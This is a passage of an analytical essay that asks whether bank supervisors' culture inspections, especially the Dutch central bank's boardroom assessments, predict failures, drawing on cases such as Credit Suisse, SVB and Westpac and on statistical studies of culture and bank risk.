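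Conley and colleagues, however, concluded from their interviews that most inspections were relatively uneventful and uncovered few serious problems that needed major remedies. The two accounts may be compatible, because DNB calls risks "serious" even at orange institutions, where it mainly handles them through dialogue. If most of the troubled boards were orange, inspectors could have found serious risks at more than half of the boards while seldom demanding drastic changes. A count of boards by colour would settle this, but DNB has not published one.

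By January 2023, DNB could report on 19 banks. Most had made efforts to improve decision-making since the early years. They prepared better, shared information earlier and recorded the opinions of their control functions. Yet half of the banks still had problems with their decision-making process, such as it being slow, complicated or too detailed. About half also did too little to involve the control functions and other interested parties. Over half had boards with little cohesion, and almost a third had leaders who handled disagreements badly.

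Banks improved most in matters they could arrange through procedures. DNB saw less progress in reflection and in frank discussion of how directors worked together. This may only mean that procedures are easier to change. It would also fit the worry that banks learn to produce what a supervisor can easily check. For example, recording the risk officer's opinion in the minutes does not show that anyone considered it.

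Again, about half of the 19 banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture. These banks had less critical dialogue and gave their control functions and supervisory boards less room to contribute. At one of them, senior managers thought they were "invincible" at risk management and saw little point in looking for improvements. The finding is plausible, because people who believe they have risk under control have less reason to welcome objections.

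But the finding is partly circular. DNB judged the banks' optimism by comparing it with practice, and one of its examples of bad practice was involving the risk and compliance staff too late. A bank that neglected these staff was therefore more likely to count as too optimistic. DNB could test the finding better by recording the banks' self-ratings before the inspection and having people who have not seen them assess the dialogue.

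In both publications, DNB judges its own work. Its staff chose the institutions, carried out the inspections, decided what counted as improvement and wrote up the results. The 2015 book does cite a favourable evaluation by an independent consultancy, in which board members at nine institutions, experts and the finance ministry praised the inspectors' professionalism and the method. This praise is better evidence that people respected the programme than that it made banks safer, and the board members may have been reluctant to criticise a supervisor they still had to deal with.

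Newer totals do not seem to exist. DNB says in its current strategy that behavioural problems are often among the root causes of serious trouble and that its supervisors can recognise the signs, but it gives no new results. The ECB's report planned for early 2027 will cover only good practices, so it is unlikely to include new totals either. DNB could publish, without naming any bank, how many boards it had placed in each colour and how many had moved to a better colour by the next visit.

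## Whether assessments warned of later bank failures: the case record

Inspectors who tell a board that its habits are dangerous are making a forecast. DNB has made such forecasts since about 2010, so some of them should be checkable by now, but the public record consists of a handful of banks that got into well-publicised trouble. These cases show fairly well what supervisors knew and when, but not how often an adverse assessment proves right.

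### What a fair test needs

A researcher would need a list of every bank the supervisor had assessed, with each verdict and its date. Dates matter because once a bank has failed, almost anything about its board can look like a warning sign. The researcher would also need to know what happened to all the banks, including those the supervisor cleared and the false alarms, which are banks it criticised that then did well.

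It would also help to define failure beforehand. Of the six banks discussed below, only Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The other four stayed in business but got into serious legal trouble over money laundering. DNB originally forecast that bad habits would lead to solvency and liquidity problems, so strictly speaking only the two collapses are relevant to that forecast.

An invented example shows why the full list matters. Suppose a supervisor assesses 100 banks and flags 55 as having a dangerous culture. Over the next ten years, 10 of the 100 fail, including 8 of the flagged banks.

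| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 43 | 45 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The supervisor could truthfully claim to have flagged 80% of the failures. But a flag raises a bank's estimated chance of failing only from 10% to about 15% (8 out of 55), and not being flagged lowers it to about 4% (2 out of 45). The supervisor raises nearly six false alarms for every failure it correctly flags.

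Such a flag would still be useful, because a flagged bank is about three times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. That is a good reason to spend more time on the bank, but not to dismiss its board. The flag is weak mainly because so many banks receive it. If the supervisor had flagged only 20 banks and still caught 8 of the failures, a flagged bank would have a 40% chance of failing. Having 55 flags is a realistic concern, since DNB reported serious problems at more than half of the boards it had assessed by 2015.

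Even complete results for 100 banks might not show whether the assessments predicted failures. A supervisor who picked 55 of the banks at random would have about a 9% chance of including at least 8 of the 10 that later failed.

Nobody outside DNB can fill in this table for the Netherlands, because DNB keeps its verdicts on individual banks confidential. Publishing them would not be enough to show how well DNB foresees failures, because a supervisor tries to prevent the failures it foresees. Each time it succeeds, a correct forecast looks like a false alarm. If the supervisor's pressure had saved 4 of the 8 flagged banks that failed in the example, the failure rate among flagged banks would have been 7%, against 4% for the rest. If it had saved 6, flagged banks would have looked slightly safer than the rest.

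DNB could partly address these difficulties by depositing its dated ratings with an outside body that would release them after ten years. Researchers could then compare flagged banks that DNB pressed hard with similar flagged banks that it had no time to revisit. Because DNB's team is small, there are probably some of the latter. Statistical studies avoid some of these difficulties by measuring culture at many banks at once, but they seldom have access to a supervisor's own judgements.

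### What people involved in the Dutch inspections thought

Without such data, the next best evidence comes from interviews with people who took part. Conley and colleagues invited a wide range of them and interviewed all 25 who accepted, usually for about an hour. This is an opportunity sample, so it can't show how common an opinion is. The researchers believe they reached every DNB employee who had planned or carried out the programme up to early 2017, but several bankers declined, and the executive board of one large bank discussed the request before turning it down. Some may have refused because an inspection had gone badly for them. As the researchers point out, those inspections could still have been effective, so it is unclear whether the missing interviews would have made the programme look more or less effective.

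DNB's staff all thought the inspections at least forced bankers to think about their culture, and many compared the process to holding up a mirror. Bankers disagreed about whether the inspections did any good. One disliked some of the remarks about his leadership style but found them very useful. One bank took its good result as a reason to ask no further questions. Another banker said he could not imagine any culture programme that worked.

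The lawyers and consultants who advise banks were also divided. One had seen the culture of several banks change. Another saw no evidence yet that the programme was working. This adviser had noticed changes in two boardrooms, but they seemed to have more to do with worries about public opinion than with the programme. Some of the lawyers believed bankers were waiting for DNB to tell them what to do instead of thinking for themselves, but the bankers did not think so.

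These opinions concern whether the inspections were useful, not whether the inspectors' forecasts came true. A director can learn a lot from an inspector who is wrong about the bank's prospects. Conley and colleagues did not design their study to measure effectiveness, and concluded that the programme's tangible effect was unproven.

They also doubted that the programme would work as well in other countries. Interviewees repeatedly described Dutch business culture as "horizontal", meaning that people expect to work things out together as near equals. The Dutch have a word, *polder*, for a discussion that builds consensus. A Dutch chief executive may accept an official's comments on how he treats his colleagues, while an American one might well call a lawyer. If so, evidence that the method works in the Netherlands would only weakly suggest that it works in the United States.

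### ING and ABN AMRO

The Dutch cases should be the most informative, because DNB's psychologists were already at work when the failings occurred. In September 2018, ING's €775 million settlement of a criminal case became public. According to DutchNews.nl's *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously* (2018), ING, the largest Dutch bank, had let money laundering continue unimpeded for several years. Prosecutors dated the failings to 2010–2016, which almost matches the first years of DNB's programme. In April 2021, ABN AMRO agreed to pay €480 million in a similar case covering 2014 to 2020.

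It is not publicly known whether DNB had inspected behaviour and culture at ING or ABN AMRO before their settlements. DNB had inspected 20 banks by 2015 but named none. Most of the 19 banks in its 2023 review were important to financial stability, as ING and ABN AMRO are. It therefore seems likely that DNB had inspected at least one of the two before its settlement, but this is an inference. The 2018 investigation of ABN AMRO's chair is not evidence of such an inspection, because it concerned one person's performance.

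If DNB inspected ING's board in 2013 and found it healthy, that would suggest a supervisor can learn little about the departments that check customers by watching directors argue. If DNB warned the board and the board ignored it, the inspectors diagnosed the problem correctly and the weakness was in the follow-up. If DNB never inspected ING, the case is not evidence about the method, although it raises questions about how DNB chose which banks to inspect.

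It is easier to establish what DNB said after the settlement. It told the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, that ING was not the only bank at fault and that executives should become more involved in preventing money laundering. Hoekstra agreed, telling members of parliament that culture begins at the top. DNB also said that banks were still not taking their responsibilities seriously enough, despite earlier measures and extra emphasis on the rules. So DNB had apparently known that banks were weak in this area and had pressed them about it, without enough effect. But this was ordinary supervision of legal compliance, and DNB had a reason to stress that it had raised the subject before, because the largest bank it supervised had just paid €775 million.

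### Commonwealth Bank and the 36 self-assessments

Australia offers more published evidence, but its best-known assessment came after the problems it describes. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors, Commonwealth Bank admitted in 2017 to more than 53,000 breaches of anti-money-laundering rules and later paid a A$700 million penalty. After this and other problems, APRA set up an inquiry into the bank. The inquiry published its final report in May 2018.

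The inquiry mainly found that continued financial success had made the bank less alert. APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) recounts that the bank was complacent and insular, dealt with risks only once they had caused trouble, and did not learn from its mistakes. Its managers were also so collegial that they criticised each other too little. This fits Schein's idea that success entrenches the assumptions behind it. However, the inquiry was explaining trouble that had already happened, and investigators who know that a bank has broken the law will find complacency easier to see. Another profitable bank with equally collegial managers might have had no such trouble.

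APRA then asked the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to compare themselves with the inquiry's findings, and had all of their answers by mid-December 2018. This was closer to a fair test because the institutions answered much the same questions at about the same time, and APRA had not selected them for having broken the law.

Almost all of them admitted to a range of shortcomings, though less severe than Commonwealth Bank's. APRA concluded that the bank's weaknesses were not unique. This was a good reason to press the whole industry, but a finding that applies to nearly every institution does little to help predict which one will fail. In the example of 100 banks, a supervisor who flagged all of them would catch every failure, but each flagged bank would still have a 10% chance of failing, the same as before.

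Self-assessments are a poor way to measure the severity of the weaknesses that institutions admitted, which might otherwise have distinguished one institution from another. A few boards treated the exercise as box-ticking and argued that Commonwealth Bank's problems could not apply to a business like theirs. Boards in general judged themselves and senior executives noticeably more favourably than the rest of the institution. Many described a well-governed company whose board challenged management appropriately, while admitting weaknesses in most of the areas that the inquiry had covered. APRA wondered whether they had a blind spot. An institution with a candid board could easily have looked worse in its self-assessment than one with a complacent board.

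APRA also learned that boards and senior managers had already known about most of the weaknesses, some of them for a long time. The institutions attributed their slow progress in fixing them to competing priorities and a lack of money or staff. APRA noticed that they often prioritized such problems only when a regulator was looking or something had gone wrong. If that is typical, having an outsider find weaknesses would help less than one might hope.

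### Westpac

Westpac, one of the 36, comes closest to a written warning followed by a disaster, but the order of events weakens the example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2009 | Westpac fails to report a large number of international transfers |
| August 2018 | Westpac tells AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, about the failure |
| November 2018 | Westpac sends its self-assessment to APRA |
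| July 2019 | APRA raises Westpac's capital requirement by A$500 million |
| November 2019 | AUSTRAC sues Westpac, alleging more than 23 million breaches, and the chief executive leaves |
| July 2020 | Westpac publishes a reassessment |

In Westpac's candid self-assessment, a team of employees and outside consultants wrote that the bank managed non-financial risks, such as breaking the law or making operational errors, less maturely than financial ones. According to AICD, people in interviews and focus groups often spoke of being "fearful", and more than a quarter of the employees surveyed did not agree that they felt safe raising concerns. Westpac rated its speak-up culture red on its own risk dashboard.

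The assessment recorded all of this a year before AUSTRAC sued. But Westpac had reported the missing transfers three months before the team finished its work, and APRA had just told every institution what to look for, so it would have been surprising if the team had not found weak management of non-financial risk. The assessment also came far too late to prevent most of the breaches. A similar one in 2012 might have prevented them, and would have been much better evidence that culture assessments give early warning.

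The team's one real forecast was that stronger risk management would take time to build and that, until then, the weakness might contribute to further issues. In its reassessment, Westpac (2020) says this "has proved to be the case". The forecast deserves some credit, but it was vague, and a large bank is likely to have further issues of some kind within two years.

Westpac also found considerable overlap between the causes of the alleged money-laundering failings and those of its wider cultural problems. In a stock-exchange filing, it named three main causes of the failings: people did not understand some of the risks well enough, nobody had clear responsibility for the whole process, and there was too little expertise. These causes are believable, but the bank named them after it knew the outcome. Someone observing a board meeting would also miss most of them. An inspector might see that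 directors asked few questions about money laundering, but would need to talk to the people who ran the payment systems to learn that no one was responsible for the reports.

The more useful lesson may be how little Westpac changed after its self-assessment. Westpac (2019) reported that it had implemented about 20% of the recommendations when APRA imposed the higher capital requirement in July 2019. The requirement was mild, lowering the bank's main capital ratio by about 0.16 percentage points from 10.64%. By May 2020 Westpac counted 30 of the 45 recommendations as implemented "from a design standpoint", which presumably means that the new arrangements existed but staff did not yet reliably follow them. The bank conceded that the programme had lacked momentum and started a new one.

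### Credit Suisse

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had many warnings about Credit Suisse well before the bank collapsed. It carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) counts 382 points on which the supervisor required the bank to act, 113 of which it had classed as high-risk or critical. FINMA had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. In March 2023, clients were withdrawing money so fast that the bank was close to insolvency, and the authorities arranged for UBS to take it over.

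This was general supervision. FINMA's specialists covered risk management, capital, liquidity, IT, cyber risk and governance, and its account mentions no psychologists. But FINMA reached conclusions about culture and told the bank about them in time. After heavy losses in 2021 linked to Greensill, a finance company, and Archegos, an investment firm, FINMA sent the chairman a special letter. In it, FINMA doubted that the current management could run the bank in difficult situations or strike a proper balance between risk and return over the long term. The letter came about two years before the collapse and is probably the clearest dated warning in these cases.

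The case also gives some support to DNB's view that trouble can show in a bank's behaviour before it shows in the accounts. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout and had comfortable liquidity reserves in the summer of 2022. A supervisor who looked only at those figures would have been less worried than FINMA was.

However, the capital figures looked good partly because FINMA had relaxed the rules. In 2017 it let the bank phase in a stricter way of valuing its subsidiaries. Without this relief, the bank would have narrowly missed its capital requirement in 2021 and missed it by a wide margin in 2022, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024). So ordinary financial supervision could also have given a warning, and a more measurable one. Newspapers had also reported the bank's scandals for years, so FINMA's doubts about its managers may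 have added little to what an attentive reader already knew.

The 382 points that FINMA recorded at Credit Suisse are hard to interpret without the equivalent number for UBS, which survived and bought Credit Suisse. FINMA says it carried out about 20 such reviews a year at each bank. The Credit Suisse total would be striking if FINMA had recorded 100 points at UBS, but would mean very little if it had recorded 350.

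People disagree about whether FINMA did enough about its findings. It ordered the bank to hold more capital, restricted some of its business and made it record the responsibilities of about 600 senior managers. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new. The turnover caused problems because departing managers took knowledge with them, and at one point the chair of the audit committee also had to lead the risk committee. A new chairman, António Horta-Osório, told employees that each of them was primarily a risk manager and encouraged them to speak up. He then resigned after an internal investigation, which probably weakened that message. The episode supports DNB's warning that replacing executives may leave the underlying problem in place.

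FINMA (2023) concluded that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". It could not impose fines, and it could publish its enforcement proceedings only in exceptional cases. It also lacked a "senior managers regime", a set of rules that makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. The parliamentary inquiry was more critical of FINMA. It blamed the bank's leaders for the collapse and found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused it, but judged that FINMA's supervision had been intensive without having enough effect. It also regretted that FINMA had never declared that the bank no longer guaranteed proper business conduct, a condition of its licence.

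The inquiry is the more independent source, because FINMA was explaining its own role in a disaster and asking for new powers in the same document. Still, removing that recognition would have been drastic for a bank that depended on confidence, and it might have set off the run that FINMA feared.

Psychologists in the boardroom might have helped to explain why the bank's fixes never lasted, or why it so often failed to give FINMA full information. But FINMA had already told the board that the bank's risk culture was poor, and psychologists would have added little to that finding.

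### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups in California, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-dated bonds and in 2022 sold the contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. Rates kept rising and the bonds lost value. When depositors withdrew money, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and its announcement of the loss started a run.

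The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and SVB's federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks later. The review counted 31 open supervisory findings at SVB when it failed, compared with about 10 at other banks, as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported. The Federal Reserve's list of open issues leaves out four more about consumer compliance. Most of the 31 were about governance and controls, by Starling Insights' count.

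Unlike the Credit Suisse figure, the SVB figure can be compared with an average for other banks, and the difference is large. The comparison is still not a fair test, because an average of 10 does not show how many other banks had 30 findings and survived. A new team had also taken over SVB's supervision in 2021 because the bank had grown, and a new team may well find more problems in its first two years than an established one.

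The content of the findings matters more than their number. Some of the open findings at SVB concerned its outside suppliers, its software development and its checks on sanctioned countries, none of which caused its failure. Supervisors had noted risks in its liquidity, capital and management every year from 2020 to 2022. But they did not announce until November 2022 that they planned to lower its rating over interest-rate risk, and the bank failed before they did. According to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight*, supervisors cited 54 matters at SVB before it failed, yet never ordered it to change the bond holdings that contributed to the collapse. The figure is higher than 31 presumably because the bank had resolved some of the 54.

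Sources disagree somewhat about how much the supervisors understood. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the vulnerabilities they did identify. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the approach to supervising SVB had not evolved with the bank's risks. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* reports that Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said supervisors knew of the main weaknesses at least nine months before the bank failed and did not act appropriately.

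Bowman has since commissioned a further review from Starling, the company behind Starling Insights. The Federal Reserve Board's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says its purpose is to find out what kept supervisors from identifying the problems or acting on them promptly. The first report, in September 2026, mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* describes how the report blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, rather than deregulation. The second report, on 30 November, drew on interviews with current and former officials. A Chinese news summary, 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), says the report found that supervisors did a great deal, but none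 of it fixed the central problem of interest-rate risk.

Starling's explanation warrants some caution because the company sells culture-risk services and so has an interest in finding that culture was to blame. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different conflict of interest in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She objected that Starling has ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of bank rules before SVB failed, and that Bowman had voted for those changes. Two of the three earlier reviews named the looser rules as a contributing factor. But the official reviews, Bowman and Starling all agree that supervisors had found serious weaknesses before the bank failed and did too little about them.

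Starling's interviews also give a little evidence about Silicon Valley Bank's culture. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* summarises what 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told Starling. One thought that the staff who should have checked the business lacked talent or expertise, and said that management, after selling the bank's protection against rising rates, believed rates were peaking. Another recalled finding weaknesses in every area that a 2021 liquidity review examined. Memories recorded years after a famous failure are less reliable than documents from the time, although the 2021 review took place before the failure.

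Management's belief about interest rates at SVB is a good example of what a psychological inspection might have examined, though nobody describes the bank's supervision as one. Inspectors could have asked who argued against the decision to sell the protection. If no one had, they would have had a specific reason to worry about interest-rate risk, which might have stood out more than another entry on a list of 54.

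### Failing to detect and failing to act

At Credit Suisse and SVB, supervisors had identified serious weaknesses before the collapse, and boards across Australia already knew most of their own. This suggests that finding weaknesses is easier than getting banks to fix them. Suppose supervisors detect 80% of the banks heading for failure but turn around only a quarter of those. They would prevent 20% of failures. Perfect detection would raise this to 25%, whereas doubling their success at turning banks around would raise it to 40%. On these invented figures, a better inspection method is worth having mainly if it also helps boards to change. DNB would say the challenging dialogue serves this purpose.

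But a collection of failures exaggerates how often supervisors see a problem and do nothing useful about it. In the version of the earlier example where the supervisor saved 4 of the 8 flagged banks, 6 banks still failed, and investigators would find an unheeded warning in the files of 4 of them. The public would hear that the supervisor had known about two-thirds of the failures but would not hear about the 4 banks it had saved.

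Investigators will also nearly always find some warning in a large bank's file, because when a supervisor carries out 20 reviews a year, at least one finding will probably resemble whatever goes wrong later. A stricter test is whether supervisors identified the weakness that brought down the bank and treated it as more urgent than the rest. FINMA's letter about Credit Suisse's management comes fairly close to meeting this test. The file on SVB does not, since supervisors gave interest-rate risk no special urgency until four months before the bank failed. A supervisor who records dozens of problems without knowing which could bring down the bank has only partly detected the danger, so some apparent failures to act are failures to judge which problems mattered.

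The Dutch inspections might do better on this point, because they study one decision closely and tell the board about a few patterns instead of giving it a long list. The published cases are not enough to tell whether they do. DNB could provide some evidence with fairly little effort by disclosing whether it had inspected ING and ABN AMRO before their settlements and, if so, what colour it had given them. It may legally need the banks' consent to do this.

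## Whether measured culture predicts bank outcomes: statistics and experiments

Researchers seldom see a supervisor's verdicts on individual banks, so they have measured culture in other ways and compared the results with how the banks fared. Their work could support inspections like DNB's, but only if three claims hold. The first is that measures of culture correlate with bank outcomes, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The second is that they predict those outcomes better than the financial figures a supervisor already has, and the evidence for it is partial. The third is that an inspector who interviews directors and watches a meeting is measuring the same thing as the researchers, and there is hardly any evidence for it.

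### A culture score for UK banks

The most direct test is in a Bank of England working paper, *Organisational culture and bank risk*, in which Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) scored banks' culture without asking employees about it. They explain in a post on the Bank's staff blog, *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, that people who know they are being studied try to make a good impression, and that even honest employees may regard an odd culture as normal because it is the only one they know.

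The researchers instead used 20 "unobtrusive indicators", which are traces that a bank leaves in the ordinary course of business.

| Dimension of culture | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Attention to detail | Whether the bank sends the regulator its data on time and without errors |
| Inclusivity | The mix of genders and ages at senior levels |
| Customer orientation | The number, value and outcome of customer complaints |
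| Risk orientation | How risky the bank's assets are under capital rules compared with other banks' assets, and any extra capital that supervisors require |
| Integrity | The frequency and cost of internal fraud, and whistleblowers' reports to the supervisor |

They put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, took a simple average for each of 150 banks and building societies, and compared this score with the bank's "z-score", which measures how far it is from insolvency. For example, if a bank earns 1% of its assets in a typical year and has equity worth 8% of its assets, its earnings would have to fall by 9 percentage points to wipe out the equity. If the standard deviation of its earnings is 1 percentage point, that fall is 9 standard deviations, so its z-score is 9.

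Banks with better culture scores were further from insolvency two years later, even after the researchers controlled for size and the make-up of the balance sheet. A culture score one standard deviation higher was associated with 25% less risk. The researchers also express this result as a 50% higher risk of failure for a bank two standard deviations below the average.

That difference is useful but not decisive. In the invented example of 100 banks, a supervisor's flag raised a bank's chance of failing from 10% to about 15%, also an increase of roughly 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, perhaps only three or four of the 150 banks are that far below the average. The 50% also refers to distance from insolvency rather than to the number of banks that failed.

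Risk could also affect culture, for example if risky banks attract people who like taking risks. Suss and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks that were alike in other respects and by using an instrumental variable, a factor assumed to influence risk only through culture. Both tests suggested that culture affects risk, though the instrumental variable result is reliable only if that assumption holds.

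The main weakness is that the culture score includes two measures of risk: the bank's z-score and the extra capital its supervisor demands. A bank with riskier assets tends to have more variable earnings, which lowers its z-score, and supervisors demand extra capital from banks that already worry them. Part of the score may therefore be an early measure of the risk it is supposed to predict. Recalculating the score without these two indicators would show how much of the 25% remains.

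### What unobtrusive indicators miss

Unobtrusive indicators have advantages over DNB's method. They are cheap, they cover every bank in the same way, and a supervisor can recalculate them each quarter. They are also harder to manipulate, because a chief executive who behaves well for a three-hour meeting can't easily remove two years of customer complaints.

Outsiders can collect some of the data without the firm's agreement, including court records, fines, published complaints and employee reviews on job websites. The UK researchers also had banks' mandatory reports to their regulator and confidential letters from whistleblowers, so a researcher without the regulator's files could not have built the same score.

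Many of the indicators are ambiguous. If two banks each suffer ten internal frauds in a year, and one detects eight while the other detects two, the bank with the better controls will have the worse record. A bank with no whistleblowers may have no misconduct to report, or it may have frightened its staff into silence. Employee reviews come from people who choose to write them, and they may be angrier than their colleagues or may be writing good reviews because a manager asked them to.

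Many of these traces also appear late. Customers complain after a bank has sold them something unsuitable, and a court may take years to rule on the sale. None of the 20 indicators shows how a board makes decisions, so a supervisor could learn from them that something is probably wrong at a bank, but not what to ask the directors to change.

Suss and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have a reason to improve it. Banks that knew the indicators could focus on improving them and neglect other things that matter. The researchers suggest that supervisors may have to change the measure over time, although this would make it harder to compare one year with another.

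The score did at least track UK banks as a group, and it showed no overall improvement between 2014 and 2020, according to O'Connor's *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned*. A 2019 survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, also found little change, although the researchers consider surveys unreliable. Similar results for the group don't show that the two methods would identify the same banks as having a poor culture.

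### Staff surveys and company texts

Employees together see far more of a bank than its directors do, though their accounts may be unreliable. Sheedy and Griffin, two Australian researchers, surveyed staff in 113 business units at three large banks. Their 2014 interim report, *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, found that colleagues in 95% of the units shared a view of the risk culture, whether good or bad. Scores also differed between units of the same bank. Staff behaved better towards risk where a favourable culture was combined with robust risk processes and structures.

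This outcome is behaviour, and a link between culture and behaviour is far from evidence that culture predicts losses or failures. A survey can also create part of such a link, because an employee who is unhappy in a unit may rate both its culture and their colleagues' behaviour poorly. The agreement among colleagues is the stronger result, because people in a unit who describe the same culture are probably describing something real.

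Sheedy and Griffin (2018) concluded in *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* that banks should measure risk culture locally, and that senior leaders need independent assessments because they cannot rely on their own perceptions. The second conclusion supports DNB's practice of sending in outsiders. However, DNB mostly studies boards, which fits less well with the advice to measure locally.

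Other researchers measure culture from what banks write. *Does Espoused Risk Culture Pay?* (Bianchi, Carretta and colleagues, 2019) builds an indicator from the FSB's framework and applies it to a large sample of European banks from 2004 to 2017. Banks with a sounder risk culture by this measure performed better. An earlier draft, *Risk Culture in Banks* (Bianchi, Farina and Fiordelisi, 2016), covers the largest European banks up to 2014 and links the measure to greater stability and better loans. It describes the method as quantitative text analysis. In this kind of analysis, researchers typically assign words to each theme and a computer counts how often a bank uses them.

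The word "espoused" in the later title describes the method's weakness. In Schein's terms, the method captures the values people profess, which may differ from the assumptions they act on. The sample also runs past 2014, when the FSB published its guidance. After that, any bank that wanted to please its supervisor had reason to write about challenge and accountability. Results from before 2013, when the FSB's draft came out, would be more convincing, because banks did not yet know which words supervisors would look for.

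*Does risk culture matter?* compares risk-culture scores for 81 European banks with their results in the ECB's 2014 stress test and finds a relationship. But a stress test calculates what a severe recession would do to a bank's balance sheet, so the paper links culture to projected results rather than actual ones.

*Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) uses data on individual loans, so it comes closer to showing how culture might cause losses. Banks whose culture leaned towards aggressive competition approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and attached fewer covenants (conditions that protect the lender). They later lost more on their loans and contributed more to risk in the financial system. Banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite. The researchers say that differences in business model do not explain the results,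 but this is difficult to establish because a bank that has decided to grow quickly will probably both talk about competition and approve more loans.

### The standing of risk officers before 2008

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used a narrower measure, the weight a bank gave to its risk managers. They studied 72 large, publicly traded US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Their index has six items. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

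The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample from 1995 to 2010. A bank with an index one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. For a bank with average tail risk, that means its shares fell by about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

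The differences were larger in the financial crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their shares did better. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% less tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets. The 89% is relative to the average return in two bad years, so the difference in profit may have been modest. The researchers advise great caution about the crisis figures, because banks with strong and weak risk managers may have differed in other ways.

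It isn't clear how strong risk managers helped their banks. The most obvious explanation is that they kept the banks away from risky mortgage securities, but the evidence for this lost its statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

Whether the study measures culture is also doubtful. It would under APRA's scheme, which includes governance, but not under DNB's, which lists governance separately. The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in different years, so it can't be explained by anything that stays the same about a bank. The researchers give risk culture as an example. A bank might still have become more cautious and promoted its risk officer at the same time, although further tests suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

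The study also shows that an indicator stops distinguishing between banks once all of them meet it. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them had one by 2008. Pay still distinguished between them in 2009, when fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives.

### Banks that did badly in two crises

If culture is as persistent as Schein's definition implies, a bank with a dangerous culture should get into trouble repeatedly. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) tested a similar idea by comparing banks' losses in the 1998 crisis with their losses in the financial crisis that began in 2007. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors fled from risky securities and bank shares fell sharply. The study covered 347 US banks that existed both then and in 2006.

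A bank might learn from a bad experience and do better the next time, and executives have said that they learned. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, its chief executive, who had also run the bank in 1998, said, "We learned a ton in '98".

For each percentage point a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost on average 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. After controlling for other differences between banks, a 1998 return one standard deviation lower was associated with a return 6.1 points lower in the later crisis. This was nearly as large as the 7.0 points associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in leverage, the size of a bank's assets relative to its equity. The lower 1998 return was also associated with a 5-point higher probability of failure, a large increase given that only 7.5% of the banks (26 of them) failed.

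The researchers also checked whether the link held when one of the two periods was calm. Returns over a similar period in 1997, when there was no crisis, did not predict losses in 2007 and 2008. Losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period from mid-2005 to the end of 2006 either. The 1998 losses therefore seem to have reflected something about these banks that mattered only under stress.

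The 1998 losses predicted later performance about equally well at banks that had kept their chief executive and at banks that had changed. This is consistent with DNB's warning that replacing an executive may leave the problem in place, although the study does not show why the chief executives left.

But the researchers did not measure culture. They call their explanation the "business model hypothesis", and a summary of the published version in Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) attributes the pattern to persistence in "risk culture and/or" aspects of the business model. The 51 banks that did worst in both crises differed from other banks in ways a supervisor could have found in the accounts: they had more leverage, grew much faster and relied more on short-term borrowing, which made up 18% of their liabilities in 2006, compared with 8.5% at other banks.

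These differences did not account for the whole result. Controlling for short-term borrowing left the predictive power of the 1998 losses unchanged, and controlling for growth reduced it by a quarter. Culture might explain some of what remains, but so might anything else that lasts for ten years and does not appear on a balance sheet. The 1998 losses also had predictive power only among the larger half of the banks, even though small banks' shares had fallen just as far that year. If a persistent culture were the main cause, we would expect at least some effect at small banks too. Large banks may instead have counted on a government rescue, or found it harder to change.

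Ellul and Yerramilli also found that the banks with the most tail risk during the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade. These banks did not strengthen it any more than other banks did, which suggests that they drew no extra lessons from the crisis.

### The coin-toss experiments

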